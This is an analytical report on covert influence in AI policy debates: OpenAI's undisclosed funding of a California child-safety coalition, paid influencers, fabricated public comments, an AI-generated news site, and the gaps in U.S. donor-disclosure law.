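The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition debuted publicly on March 17 with 14 member organizations. OpenAI was its only funder, but neither the coalition's home page nor its list of members mentioned the company. The reported $10 million was pledged for the campaign as a whole. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* noted that it was unclear how much of the money had reached the coalition.

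Two of the 14 members resigned when they learned of OpenAI's role. Another said it first heard of the connection when the Standard called. The leader of one nonprofit told the newspaper that it was "a very grimy feeling" and that the emails had been "pretty misleading", but stopped short of calling them outright lies.

Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had refused to join after he found out about OpenAI's involvement, according to Wilkins, in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*. Golin said he didn't want OpenAI to "write their own rules for how they interact with children". (The headline on Wilkins's article is misleading, because OpenAI paid for the coalition and not for the groups' own research.)

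The emails also named Assembly members' offices as collaborators. Those members told the Standard that they had not discussed any bill with the coalition, and one office didn't know which groups belonged to it. The campaign seems to have overstated its support in the legislature to the nonprofits. A nonprofit with two employees might well join a coalition because it believes important legislators are already involved.

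Zukas and Gizmodo both suggest another motive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also has a leading role in World, a company that sells identity and age verification. This is a conflict of interest, but neither article shows that the measure would have sent customers to World. OpenAI's wish to influence the rules for ChatGPT is enough to explain the campaign.

### What was public, and what the recruits were told

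OpenAI supported the ballot measure openly. Its name was in the headline of Common Sense Media's press release, and news organizations across California covered the agreement. But the groups the campaign tried to recruit heard much less about OpenAI.

| 2026 | What the public could find out | What the emails told recruits |
|---|---|---|
| January | OpenAI and Common Sense Media jointly support the measure | No emails reported |
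| February | Critics attack the measure as OpenAI's | Common Sense Media sponsors it, with OpenAI in a flyer's fine print |
| March | News reports connect OpenAI with the coalition | The coalition has principles to endorse, with no mention of OpenAI |
| April | OpenAI founded the coalition and is its only funder | The Standard's calls inform at least one member |

California requires ballot measure committees to report their donors, and the state's Fair Political Practices Commission lists the ten largest contributors to each committee that raises at least $1 million, according to its *November 2026 Pending & Circulating Ballot*. A recruit who knew the committee's legal name could probably have looked up who was behind it, but few people check state records before replying to an email about child safety. The public records don't excuse the emails, because OpenAI's campaign knew who was paying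 and could have told the recruits in a sentence.

Some news coverage added to the confusion. NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. Viewers would have learned that OpenAI was involved but thought that the coalition had existed before OpenAI joined.

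The coalition was therefore a front group in March, even though OpenAI's interest in the subject was well known. It is slightly harder to say whether it was also astroturfing, because its members were organizations and not crowds of ordinary people. Tom Lyon, who co-developed the model, looked at the coalition's website for the Standard and said it met the "classic definition of astroturfing". He seems right, because the name refers to parents and children, and the emails presented the effort as coming from the community when a company's lawyers had started it.

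The February emails used Common Sense Media's name, and the group was in fact a sponsor of the measure. It is not known whether it saw the emails before they went out, or knew that the recruits had not heard about OpenAI's involvement.

### OpenAI's response and SB 1119

OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions about the coalition before the article appeared. In a letter to Newsom on August 28, OpenAI (2026) took credit for the ballot measure, citing its "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act" as part of its record on young people's safety, but did not mention the coalition.

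The letter asked Newsom to sign SB 1119, a chatbot bill by Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. He signed it on September 10. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to have safety plans. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the company must alert the child's parents. Legislators named the law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT.

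Much of SB 1119 resembles the January ballot measure. Both require companies to determine users' ages, undergo independent audits, give parents controls and limit targeted advertising. But critics had feared that the ballot measure would protect companies from lawsuits. Under SB 1119, companies could face legal liability if they fail to act, according to Lecher. The legislature can also amend an ordinary law by majority vote, whereas Bennett had warned that changes to the ballot measure would need a two-thirds vote.

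The law also goes well beyond OpenAI's first initiative, which had mostly repeated existing rules. Still, OpenAI got something it cared about. In its letter, the company praised the bill for recognizing that "AI is not social media" and for preserving teenagers' access to ChatGPT, including its memory of earlier conversations. On the same day, Newsom signed a much harsher law requiring social media companies to remove "addictive" features for users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms.

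The coalition may have had little to do with this result. The Assembly members named in its emails said they hadn't discussed any bill with it, and OpenAI had its own lobbyists. The letter to Newsom misled nobody about its sponsor, because it came on OpenAI's letterhead and he could discount it as much as he liked.

### How well the case fits the model

The agreement between OpenAI and Common Sense Media resembles a bear hug. OpenAI publicly put money behind one of its critics, and the critic gave up a stricter proposal. The reported $10 million was for the campaign, so Common Sense Media gained help with its cause rather than income. But the effect on legislators was similar. Until January, they could learn something from how hard Common Sense Media fought for a particular rule. Afterward, its support for the joint measure might have meant that the measure was good for children, or only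 that it was the most OpenAI would accept. Even Bennett, a former ally, told KQED, "I cannot begin to know where Mr. Steyer's mind actually is at."

Common Sense Media's cooperation with OpenAI can also be read more favorably. The group had just lost to a veto and faced an expensive campaign against a very rich company. By cooperating, it won OpenAI's public support for age checks and audits, and OpenAI later endorsed a law that contains both. A compromise can leave legislators with less information and still protect children better than a defeat would have.

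The case also supports Lyon and Maxwell's argument that a firm gains little by winning over one group if policymakers can turn to another that is equally credible. CITED, Tech Oversight California and EPIC kept lobbying, and their willingness to break with a powerful ally made their objections more convincing. The coalition may have been an attempt to win over some of the remaining groups, though nobody at OpenAI has said so.

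In the model, a bear hug works only if the firm doesn't yet know how harmful its product is, because otherwise the offer would reveal what the firm knows. OpenAI knew more than anyone else about ChatGPT's effects. According to EPIC, it had disclosed that more than a million users a week talked to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. A legislator who followed the model strictly would therefore have taken OpenAI's sudden partnership with its critic as a sign that the harm was high. In practice she should be more cautious, since the company also had ordinary reasons to avoid a costly fight with a popular children's charity.

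The example fits the covert part of the California case less well. The tutors in the example know who is paying them and demand 0.4 to lobby against their own judgment. The California groups were deceived along with the legislators, and there is no sign that anyone paid them. They probably agreed with the principles they endorsed. The campaign had already written the principles and built the website, so endorsing them took very little effort. In the example, lowering the cost of lobbying below 0.6 would by itself make lobbying uninformative.

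The groups were misled about whom they were helping. A charity may sincerely support age checks but not want to lend its name to OpenAI, which could later use the coalition to argue for a particular bill or against a stricter one. The members had endorsed a page of general principles and had no say in how the coalition would be used. Misleading them also made the coalition fragile, because a group that has been tricked has more reason to complain to a reporter than one that knowingly takes a secret payment.

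That may make this kind of campaign easier to detect than Lyon and Maxwell's model implies. In the model, the policymaker needs a staff of auditors who can trace hidden payments. The Standard learned a good deal by calling the coalition's members and asking what they knew about OpenAI, and a legislator's office could have made the same calls in an afternoon.

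## How supporters, messengers and public comments are bought

OpenAI's California campaign recruited organizations without telling them who was paying. Other campaigns recruit individuals, often by paying a contractor or an advertising platform for results such as sign-ups, videos, clicks or letters. The sponsor can then show legislators a large total. To interpret that total, legislators need to know what the people counted actually did and, in some cases, whether those people exist.

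### Sign-up lists

Build American AI's list of more than 500,000 supporters seems to have cost about a dollar a name. By the start of March 2026, the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads to collect sign-ups, according to Google and Meta data that Transformer examined. People had viewed the ads 10 to 12 million times, or 20 to 24 views per sign-up if nearly all the names came from the ads. Leading the Future's leaders have since said the list has close to one million names.

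The group's ads asked people to leave their contact details to help the American AI industry "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home". A sign-up is decent evidence that a real person liked this message enough to fill in a form, but weaker evidence that they support the group's main goal of replacing state AI laws with a single federal policy. Some ads opposed "state-by-state AI rules", but another said only that "Congress must act now", which someone who wants strict regulation might also support.

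The list also leaves out everyone who saw the ads and disagreed. Half a million people are about one in 500 American adults, and a rival group could probably find as many who want tougher rules for chatbots by spending the same amount. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen adults would cost much less and give a legislator a better measure of public opinion.

Supporters' actions after signing up are better evidence. If 20,000 of them phoned Congress about a bill, that would show some commitment to it. Brad Carson of the rival group Public First Action calls the list "vaporware", meaning software that is announced but never delivered. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders don't know how active the supporters are.

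A list of supporters can be politically useful even if most of them do nothing. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created a nonprofit called Stand With Crypto, which graded candidates, set up local chapters and brought supporters to the Capitol at least four times. Some members did more than fill in a form, but Transformer doubts that a significant group of voters ever cared mainly about crypto. The organization still made it awkward for politicians to dismiss the industry's demands as those of a few rich executives, because they would seem to be dismissing their own constituents too.

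### Paid influencers

An influencer's video looks more personal than a name on a list, and it costs much more. In 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video promoting Build American AI's message about China. Her evidence was good, because the agency running the campaign had invited her to take part and several other creators confirmed receiving similar offers. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, reprints parts of the article in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). OpenAI denies funding the network.

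The sample script was for a parent who had "just learned" about China's AI efforts and feared that China could get "personal data from me and my kids". The campaign began with left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle, and the group later wanted to add political commentators and male lifestyle influencers. Two influencers with family audiences, one of whom had 412,000 Instagram followers, posted videos in April about the importance of building AI in America. Both labeled the videos as ads but didn't name Build American AI, so viewers couldn't tell that the sponsor was a group trying to change the law.

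A video like this shows only that one person accepted the money. She may believe what she says, but viewers can't tell whether she would have said it for free. Many influencers seem willing to hide such payments. NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) reports that, in a test before the midterms, 35% of the TikTok influencers approached agreed to promote candidates without disclosing the payment. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) points out that campaigns hire creators on TikTok even though the platform bans paid political content.

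When nobody discloses a payment, researchers have to look for traces of it. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identifies more than 80 influencers on X who were probably paid to share articles about AI. It relies on the links in their posts, which pass through another web address, mycreator.studio, before opening the article. That address includes a code for the influencer and the campaign.

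Model Republic connects that address to Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm, in two main ways. Links from another address, which WIRED had already identified as one the firm used, took the same route in 2021. Many of the newer links also end at pages whose URLs list "urban_legend" as the visitor's source. A version of the firm's terms archived in 2023 promises creators a fee for each "conversion", which can be a click, a sign-up or a donation.

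More than 8,000 posts used these links, most of them unrelated to AI. At least two dozen campaigns were about AI. Most often, they attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or supported the Trump administration's position on China and chips, including Nvidia's sales there. Some of the promoted articles may also have been paid for. One site had categorized four of its five as sponsored, so a reader could mistake a paid post and a paid article for two independent opinions.

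The links are good evidence that the influencers stood to earn money, but they rarely show who the client was. One post was labeled an ad and mentioned Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, the group backed by David Sacks. The group might have paid for those campaigns, or another client might have liked the articles. The attacks on OpenAI also make it unlikely that a single sponsor with OpenAI's interests paid for all the campaigns. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, which Tom's Hardware describes as an AI safety nonprofit, so it has a side in this debate, but anyone can check where the links lead.

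Three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety view of AI, so someone on that side may have used Urban Legend as well. The Future of Life Institute also funds creators, but openly, through a grant program called the Digital Media Accelerator. Whether a viewer learns about such a grant depends on the creator. No investigation seems to have caught a safety-backed group secretly paying influencers. That is only weak evidence that none do, because critics of the industry have done much of the searching, and they have less reason to investigate their allies.

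### Election ads that leave out AI

Koltai reported for Bellingcat that the safety-backed super PACs, like Leading the Future's affiliates, ran ads praising or criticizing President Trump depending on which voters they wanted to reach. In Texas, Defending Our Values supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz while Jobs and Democracy supported the Democrat Colin Allred. The ads Koltai compared from the safety-backed and Leading the Future networks didn't mention AI.

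An industry-backed committee has a reason to avoid mentioning AI, since polls show distrust of it among voters of both parties. The safety-backed committees seem to have less reason to avoid it. They probably left it out because they thought other issues would win more votes.

By the start of April, AI-linked super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million on at least seven congressional candidates in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). If such a candidate wins after ads call him a "MAGA warrior", his win is almost no evidence of voters' views on AI. The ad may be accurate, and it involves no fake supporters. But if the super PAC later tells Congress that voters chose its AI policy, it is claiming support for a policy that nobody asked those voters about.

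### The net neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake and that the fakes came from both sides, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021).

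A $4.2 million campaign run through Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members included AT&T and Comcast, produced about 8.5 million of the comments, at about 50 cents each. The campaign hired lead generators, firms that collect and sell people's contact details. These firms were supposed to attract real people with gift cards and sweepstakes entries, but nearly all made up the responses, according to the passages of the attorney general's report quoted by Common Dreams (2021). On the other side, one college student submitted 7.7 million fake comments with automated software.

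The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, though they had ignored warning signs. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. Paying contractors for each name they collect encourages fraud, because they earn as much for an invented supporter as for a real one, with less work. A sponsor that doesn't check the names can claim more supporters and truthfully deny knowing about the fraud.

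The FCC repealed the rules, but the fake comments may not have been the reason. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that federal law requires agencies to consider the substance of comments, not their number. Both have had to read and answer public comments as federal officials, and they say that few comments in a very large batch are useful for improving a rule.

Comment totals still attract journalists' attention, and until recently anyone could inflate them without inventing names. The comment form on regulations.gov, the website where most federal agencies collect comments, asked people who attached a file how many people it represented, and accepted any number up to 999,999. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on a public lands proposal, where the displayed total jumped from 310 to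 more than a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true number was about 164,000. The government removed the question in September 2026.

### AI-assisted letters in Southern California

Officials could often recognize an organized campaign by its identical letters. AI makes it easy to give each supporter a different letter. CiviClick, a company in Washington, advertises this kind of help, and in 2025 the consultant Matt Klink used its platform to oppose proposed fees on gas furnaces and water heaters in Southern California. The regional air quality agency, which normally gets a handful of comments on an item, got more than 20,000 opposing the fees, and its board rejected the fees 7 to 5.

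Government Technology republished a Los Angeles Times investigation under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, but the article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. The agency's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed authors. Only five replied, of whom two confirmed that they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it.

This is alarming, but five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were unauthorized. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share could be from about 15% to 95%. People who had never written a comment may also have been more likely to reply. With 200 random replies, the agency could have estimated the share to within about seven percentage points.

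CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people. If so, 20,000 messages would be a response rate of about 4%, which is plausible for a campaign that reached real people. Klink said he had made it easy for residents to object to costly rules, but he didn't answer questions about who paid him. The board was also under other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the board meeting opposed the fees because of their cost. The result would have been reversed if two members had voted differently, so the emails may have mattered, but nobody can show that they decided the vote.

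In February 2026, supporters of the fees asked state and local prosecutors to investigate. CleanTechnica (2026) reported that CiviClick faced similar allegations over gas projects in North Carolina.

### Comments on a data center in New Mexico

Comments about an AI data center have also been disputed, though nothing published so far suggests that AI wrote them. Project Jupiter, a data center planned in New Mexico for Oracle and OpenAI, needs a state air quality permit. *New Mexico residents say their names used without permission* (Bowling, 2026) reported that residents of three cities said canvassers for the project had approached them, and that letters supporting the permit later carried their names without permission. An Albuquerque city councilor who opposes the project said someone had impersonated her to support it. Oracle said it was aware of the allegations, according to KRWG's *NMDOJ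 to investigate allegations of fake Project Jupiter comments* (2026).

The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, then examined all 17,419 comments. In October, *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise* (Bowling, 2026) reported his findings, which raise doubts about both sides.

| Comments | What Torrez found | Possible innocent explanation | Possible abuse |
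|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 10,600 in favor | The same form letter, from about 9,000 internet addresses | Supporters used the form on the project's website | Someone entered names without consent |
| About 4,700, mostly against | All from 17 internet addresses | A group collected letters and uploaded them | A few people wrote thousands of letters |
| 22 in the names of officials and organizations | All from one computer | Hard to think of one | Impersonation |

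Torrez said he had not established who was responsible for any comment or what they intended. Most of the form letters listed out-of-state phone numbers, which is odd for comments on a local permit, though people often keep an old number when they move. He concluded that many comments "cannot be read as a measure of public opinion" until the state verifies them.

By August the state had received reports of only about 42 possibly fraudulent comments, according to Source NM. The true number is probably higher, because people can report a false comment only if they find out about it. But many of the 10,000 form letters may have come from people who did support the data center, even if sending one took them only seconds.

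### A news site without reporters

A news site can make a sponsor's argument look like an independent reporter's finding. In April 2026, a "Michael Chen" emailed Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode to ask for a written interview about an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen said he was a reporter for a site called The Wire by Acutus, but Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, found no sign that Chen existed.

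Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, put the site's 94 articles through a program that detects AI writing. It classified 69% as entirely AI-generated and 28% as partly so. Such programs can be wrong, but the site's public code supported the result. The code included a form for giving background information to an AI, a button labeled "Generate Story Draft" and references to an "AI interviewer". People typically took 44 seconds to resolve the problems that an automated review had flagged in an article.

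The evidence about who paid for the site is much weaker. Only four posts on X linked to it, and Patrick Hynes, who runs a public relations firm called Novus, had written or shared two of them. One of Novus's clients is Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. These connections don't show that Leading the Future paid for anything, and Futurism called them "not a smoking gun". Only about 15% of the articles were about AI, and many others favored drug companies, crypto or Republican Senate candidates. Novus could have run the site for several clients, or for none in particular.

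Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that the site stopped publishing after Johnston's article, and that Leading the Future and OpenAI both distanced themselves from it. The site had almost no readers, so it probably changed few minds, but it did fool some of its sources. A Harvard professor gave it an interview and proudly shared the article, apparently unaware that he may have been talking to software. The site also included files meant to help AI systems read it. A chatbot could have repeated its articles to people who never visited, though there is no evidence that this happened.

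### Mobilizing supporters and inventing them

Support isn't fake just because a campaign paid to find it or supplied the text. Almost every campaign pays to find people who agree with it and makes it easy for them to act. A union, for example, may hire buses for a rally and give its members a letter to sign that argues only the union's side. Many people with good reasons to complain would never be heard if nobody paid an organizer to find them.

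In July 2026, a new nonprofit called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Ashley Smith, a resident of Knoxville, Tennessee, and asked her to speak up for license plate cameras made by Flock. It offered to help her write to officials with AI, but she noticed that it would supply the text only if she said she supported the cameras (Sledge, 2026, *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI*). On its website, the nonprofit describes a partnership with Flock but says it designed and managed the campaign independently.

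A critic at the advocacy group Free Press called this astroturf and said that "there are no neighbors and there are no communities". That goes too far if real residents accepted the offer, since they would have been sending officials their own opinion. But the text message was misleading because it revealed little about Flock's part in the campaign. Presenting the emails as the view of Knoxville's residents in general would also be misleading, because the campaign helped only one side. The county commission voted to cancel the Flock contract anyway.

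One test in such cases is whether the people a campaign counts would agree with how it describes them. The New Mexico officials plainly would not. Many people on Build American AI's list would probably say they want the United States to stay ahead of China, but fewer might call themselves "grassroots advocates" for replacing state AI laws. The group could avoid the problem by saying that half a million people had responded to its ads about China and jobs.

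People can also wrongly dismiss real opponents as fake. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that some technology investors now say, despite a lack of evidence, that China is paying Americans to oppose data centers in their towns. China does try to influence American debates about AI, but residents have their own reasons to worry about a gas-powered data center nearby. An official who suspects that someone is paying residents to object should look for evidence of the payments before dismissing their objections.

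## What disclosure laws reveal and what they leave hidden

An official who suspects that someone is paying for an apparently independent campaign can often check public records, but what those records show depends heavily on the legal form of the group that spent the money. The public can learn within a day that an AI company gave $1 million to a California ballot campaign shortly before the vote, but may never learn that it gave the same sum to a national advocacy nonprofit.

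| Who is speaking | Where to look | How late | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super PAC | Reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) | Up to about four months in an election year, seven in other years | Donors behind a nonprofit or company |
| 501(c)(4) | Annual tax return | Up to 11 months after the year ends | Donors' names |
| Charity | Annual tax return | Up to 11 months after the year ends | Donors' names, unless it is a private foundation |
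| Federal lobbying client | Quarterly lobbying reports | 20 days after the quarter ends | Most of the client's funders, and ads asking the public to call Congress |
| California ballot committee | State filings, and the top funders named on ads | One day for large gifts in the last 90 days | What the campaign tells possible allies in private |
| Paid influencer | The payer's reports, or a label on the post | Months, or never | The payer, if a nonprofit or a contractor hired the influencer |

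Super PACs have to reveal the most about their donors, but the disclosure can come months after a donation. Leading the Future's first report, which covers August 15 to December 31, 2025, reached the FEC on January 30, more than four months after the Brockmans' gifts.

The filings are also easy to misread. In a complaint to the FEC in May, Campaign Legal Center (2026) put Leading the Future's funding at more than $125 million, counting $50 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and another $50 million from their firm, Andreessen Horowitz. This is almost certainly the same money, because Leading the Future reported only $50.3 million from all donors in 2025, and the firm's two founders and the Brockmans account for nearly all of it.

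Lobbying reports come faster, and they name the client, the subjects and a rounded cost. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) used these reports to count 1,448 lobbyists who worked on AI for 200 software and services companies in 2025. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that major AI companies' lobbying jumped in the third quarter of 2026. A nonprofit that lobbies must name an outside funder only if the funder pays more than $5,000 toward the lobbying in a quarter and helps plan or supervise it, so a donor who only gives money, even a large sum, can stay anonymous.

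A 501(c)(4)'s tax return shows its income, its spending on lobbying and the grants it made, but the public copy omits its donors' names. Since 2020 the Internal Revenue Service hasn't routinely collected those names either. Many safety-backed groups rely on foundation grants, which eventually appear in the foundation's own return, but a gift from a company or a billionaire often appears in no public record.

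Disclosure rules for influencers have gaps. The Federal Trade Commission's rules on paid endorsements mainly cover commercial products, and federal election law generally doesn't require creators to label posts that a campaign paid for. California has required such labels since 2024, but only when a campaign committee pays for posts about a candidate or ballot measure. That law wouldn't cover a TikTok video about China and AI paid for by Build American AI.

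### Keeping a donor's name out of the filings

A donor can stay out of a super PAC's filings by giving through a nonprofit, as Public First Action's unnamed donors did. The nonprofit gave its three super PACs a total of $24.3 million, according to filings Koltai examined. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 under his own name, told Transformer that this structure "seems pretty standard".

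Nonprofits commonly fund super PACs without revealing their own donors. Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026) quotes The New York Times on a group of Democratic super PACs that spent heavily at the end of the midterms and received at least $26 million from a nonprofit that was only weeks old. A nonprofit that buys election ads itself may have to name the people who gave money for that purpose, so giving to a super PAC is often a safer way to keep its donors anonymous.

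A newly formed company can hide a donor even better than a nonprofit can, because it may not have to file a public tax return. Ardleigh Impact Corporation, registered in Delaware in 2023, gave more than $2.5 million to six political committees starting in February 2024. Campaign Legal Center alleged that someone had used the company as a "straw donor" to give money in its name. Straw donations are illegal, but outsiders can rarely prove them. Wyoming, for example, doesn't require a company to disclose its members or managers, according to WyoFile.

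Companies also appear as donors in the AI filings, though they are easier to identify. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data firm Palantir, gave American Mission $250,000 through Lonsdale Enterprises. The AI search company Perplexity may not give money in federal elections because it is a federal contractor. Leading the Future received $100,000 from Perplex AI, which Transformer calls a technically separate entity. The similar names make the connection obvious, but an unrelated name such as Lakeside Holdings would have hidden it.

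Some groups avoid election reporting through the wording of their ads. According to NOTUS (2026), a nonprofit can praise or criticize a candidate's record on AI and file only an annual tax return, as long as the ad avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". The list of phrases goes back to a footnote in *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision. Whatever their wording, broadcast ads that name a federal candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election must be reported, but this rule doesn't cover ads that run only online.

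Even the exception often leaves the donor hidden, because a group generally has to name only people who gave specifically for such ads. Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Alleges Dark Money Group Illegally Concealed Donors* (2026) describes a nonprofit that spent over $600,000 on an ad in Missouri's 2022 Senate primary and then went dormant, and nobody outside the group knows who paid for the ad.

The last method is to spend money late enough that the deadline for reporting its source falls after the vote. Lead Left PAC did this in 2026, when it spent more than $2.4 million in Democratic primaries. Press reports suggested that Republicans may have funded the PAC to help candidates they thought they could beat. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* concedes that the timing was legal.

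### Leading the Future's Delaware companies

Leading the Future has reportedly routed more than $30 million through two companies registered in Delaware on the same day, October 30, 2025. Paying through these companies hides who did the network's work, but the filings still list its donors.

When Campaign Legal Center filed its complaint, 96.8% of Think Big's spending had gone to Lantern Production Consultants, and about 94% of American Mission's had gone to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies listed mail centers in Nevada as their addresses, and neither seemed to have a website or any client outside the network. Yet the super PACs reported that the companies supplied polling, television ads, text messages and many other services. By late October, Lantern had received $21.3 million and Summit Ridge $17.4 million, according to Sledge's article for The Intercept, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading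 the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes.

A political committee must report everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, but usually not the subcontractors they hire. The FEC set out this exception in 1983 for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, whose media firm was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that none of this is true of Lantern and Summit Ridge, and that Think Big and American Mission must therefore name the firms that actually made the ads.

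The FEC has enforced this before. Louis "Woody" Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana in 1996, admitted that he had paid a phone-bank company through his media firm because he didn't want voters to learn about it. The company had ties to the white supremacist David Duke.

The current complaint is weaker than the Jenkins case in one respect, because nobody has admitted anything and the public record doesn't show who runs the two companies. It may also meet resistance at the FEC. Campaign Legal Center (2022) had earlier accused Donald Trump's 2020 campaign committees of hiding payments in the same way but on a far larger scale, with more than $750 million going through two firms. Three commissioners voted to dismiss that complaint, partly because they thought a committee must name subcontractors only if the first company merely passes the money on. If Lantern's staff choose and supervise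 the contractors, Think Big could make the same argument.

Campaign Legal Center suggests that the secrecy may protect consultants, who usually work for one party. Some may not want Democratic clients to know that they worked for a network that also backs Republicans. But the secrecy can also hide shared consultants, which investigators look for as one sign that a super PAC has illegally coordinated its spending with a candidate. Vendor lists might also help reporters find out who ran an undisclosed influencer campaign.

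Leading the Future didn't answer The Intercept's request for comment, but it had earlier told WIRED that its tactics were legal. The FEC has not ruled, because it needs four commissioners to act and has had only two. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the commission had gone 19 months without a quorum and had more than 300 enforcement cases waiting. About a third were close to the five-year limit for seeking penalties. The Senate was due to vote on two new commissioners on December 7.

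A full commission might not do much more, because no party may hold more than three of the six seats and tied votes are common. In 2024, ABC News' *A new mystery firm enters Trump's orbit* reported that divisions among the commissioners had blocked almost 30 investigations of Trump's campaign that the agency's lawyers had recommended. A super PAC deciding how much to reveal can reasonably expect any penalty to come years after the election, if at all.

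### The case for donor privacy

The strongest precedent for secrecy comes from the civil rights movement. In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued to stop the NAACP from operating in the state, and a court ordered it to hand over the names and addresses of its members there. The NAACP named its officers but refused to name ordinary members, and the court fined it $100,000. The NAACP had evidence that members had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence after their names became known. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the state could not have the list. People who expect punishment for joining a group may not join, so freedom of association can depend on privacy.

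*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) extended this protection to donors who were generally in much less danger. The foundation belongs to the political network that the industrialists Charles and David Koch built. California required charities to send its attorney general the same confidential list of large donors they sent the IRS. The state said it needed the lists to detect fraud and promised to keep them secret, but it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online.

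The Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three. California collected donor lists from tens of thousands of charities every year but had hardly ever used them to start an investigation. The majority said a disclosure rule must be "narrowly tailored", or fit its purpose closely, and that this one burdened far too many people for too little benefit. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that most donors had nothing to fear and that only charities able to show a real risk should be exempt.

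The decision was about charities' confidential reports to a state official, so it didn't give super PACs a right to hide their donors. But opponents of a broad disclosure law can now challenge it even if most of the people it covers have never received a threat.

### The case for disclosure, and the 2026 proposals

In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed companies to spend unlimited sums on elections, but it also upheld disclosure requirements by eight votes to one. The majority reasoned that voters who know who is paying can "give proper weight to different speakers and messages". This reasoning assumes that voters see the information in time and use it sensibly.

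Spending by groups that don't name their donors has still grown, reaching a record $1.9 billion in 2024, according to the Brennan Center (2026).

Campaign Legal Center's September report on the AI industry proposes stronger transparency rules, better enforcement of the ban on coordination with candidates, and an end to the legal framework that permits unlimited spending. New transparency rules would need only an ordinary law, while ending that framework would require a constitutional amendment or for the Supreme Court to reverse itself.

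An existing bill would require groups that spend more than $10,000 on elections to promptly name donors who gave more than $10,000, according to *DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026) from Senator Whitehouse's office. It would also trace money through transfers between organizations and require outside groups' ads to identify their top funders. A nonprofit could keep its other donors private by paying for election work from a separate fund and naming only those who gave to that fund.

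The bill would affect the two AI networks differently. Public First Action would have to name the large donors behind the $24.3 million it gave its super PACs. Leading the Future's main donors are already public, and Build American AI could probably keep its donors secret as long as its ads were about data centers and federal legislation and didn't include candidates. So the bill would close the larger gap in the disclosure of election money, which is in the safety-backed network, but leave most of the industry-backed nonprofit's money hidden. This isn't a good reason to oppose the bill, but it shows how much money can go into AI politics without being spent on elections.

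In *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, Issue One asks Congress to require political advertisers to disclose their donors before Election Day. Among AI groups, this requirement would have mattered most for late donors to Building the Future, Build American AI's super PAC.

Even with perfect disclosure, a company could keep legislators uninformed by openly funding a critic, as Lyon and Maxwell show in their model of the "bear hug."

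### Small donors and large ones

Suppose an OpenAI engineer gives $300 to Guardrails Alliance, a committee that opposes candidates OpenAI's president is spending money to help. Because she gave more than $200, federal law requires the committee to disclose her name, occupation and employer. Congress set that threshold in 1979, and adjusted for inflation it would be over $800 today. But a company can anonymously give $20 million to a 501(c)(4) to campaign for the rules it wants. Anthropic announced its gifts to Public First Action voluntarily.

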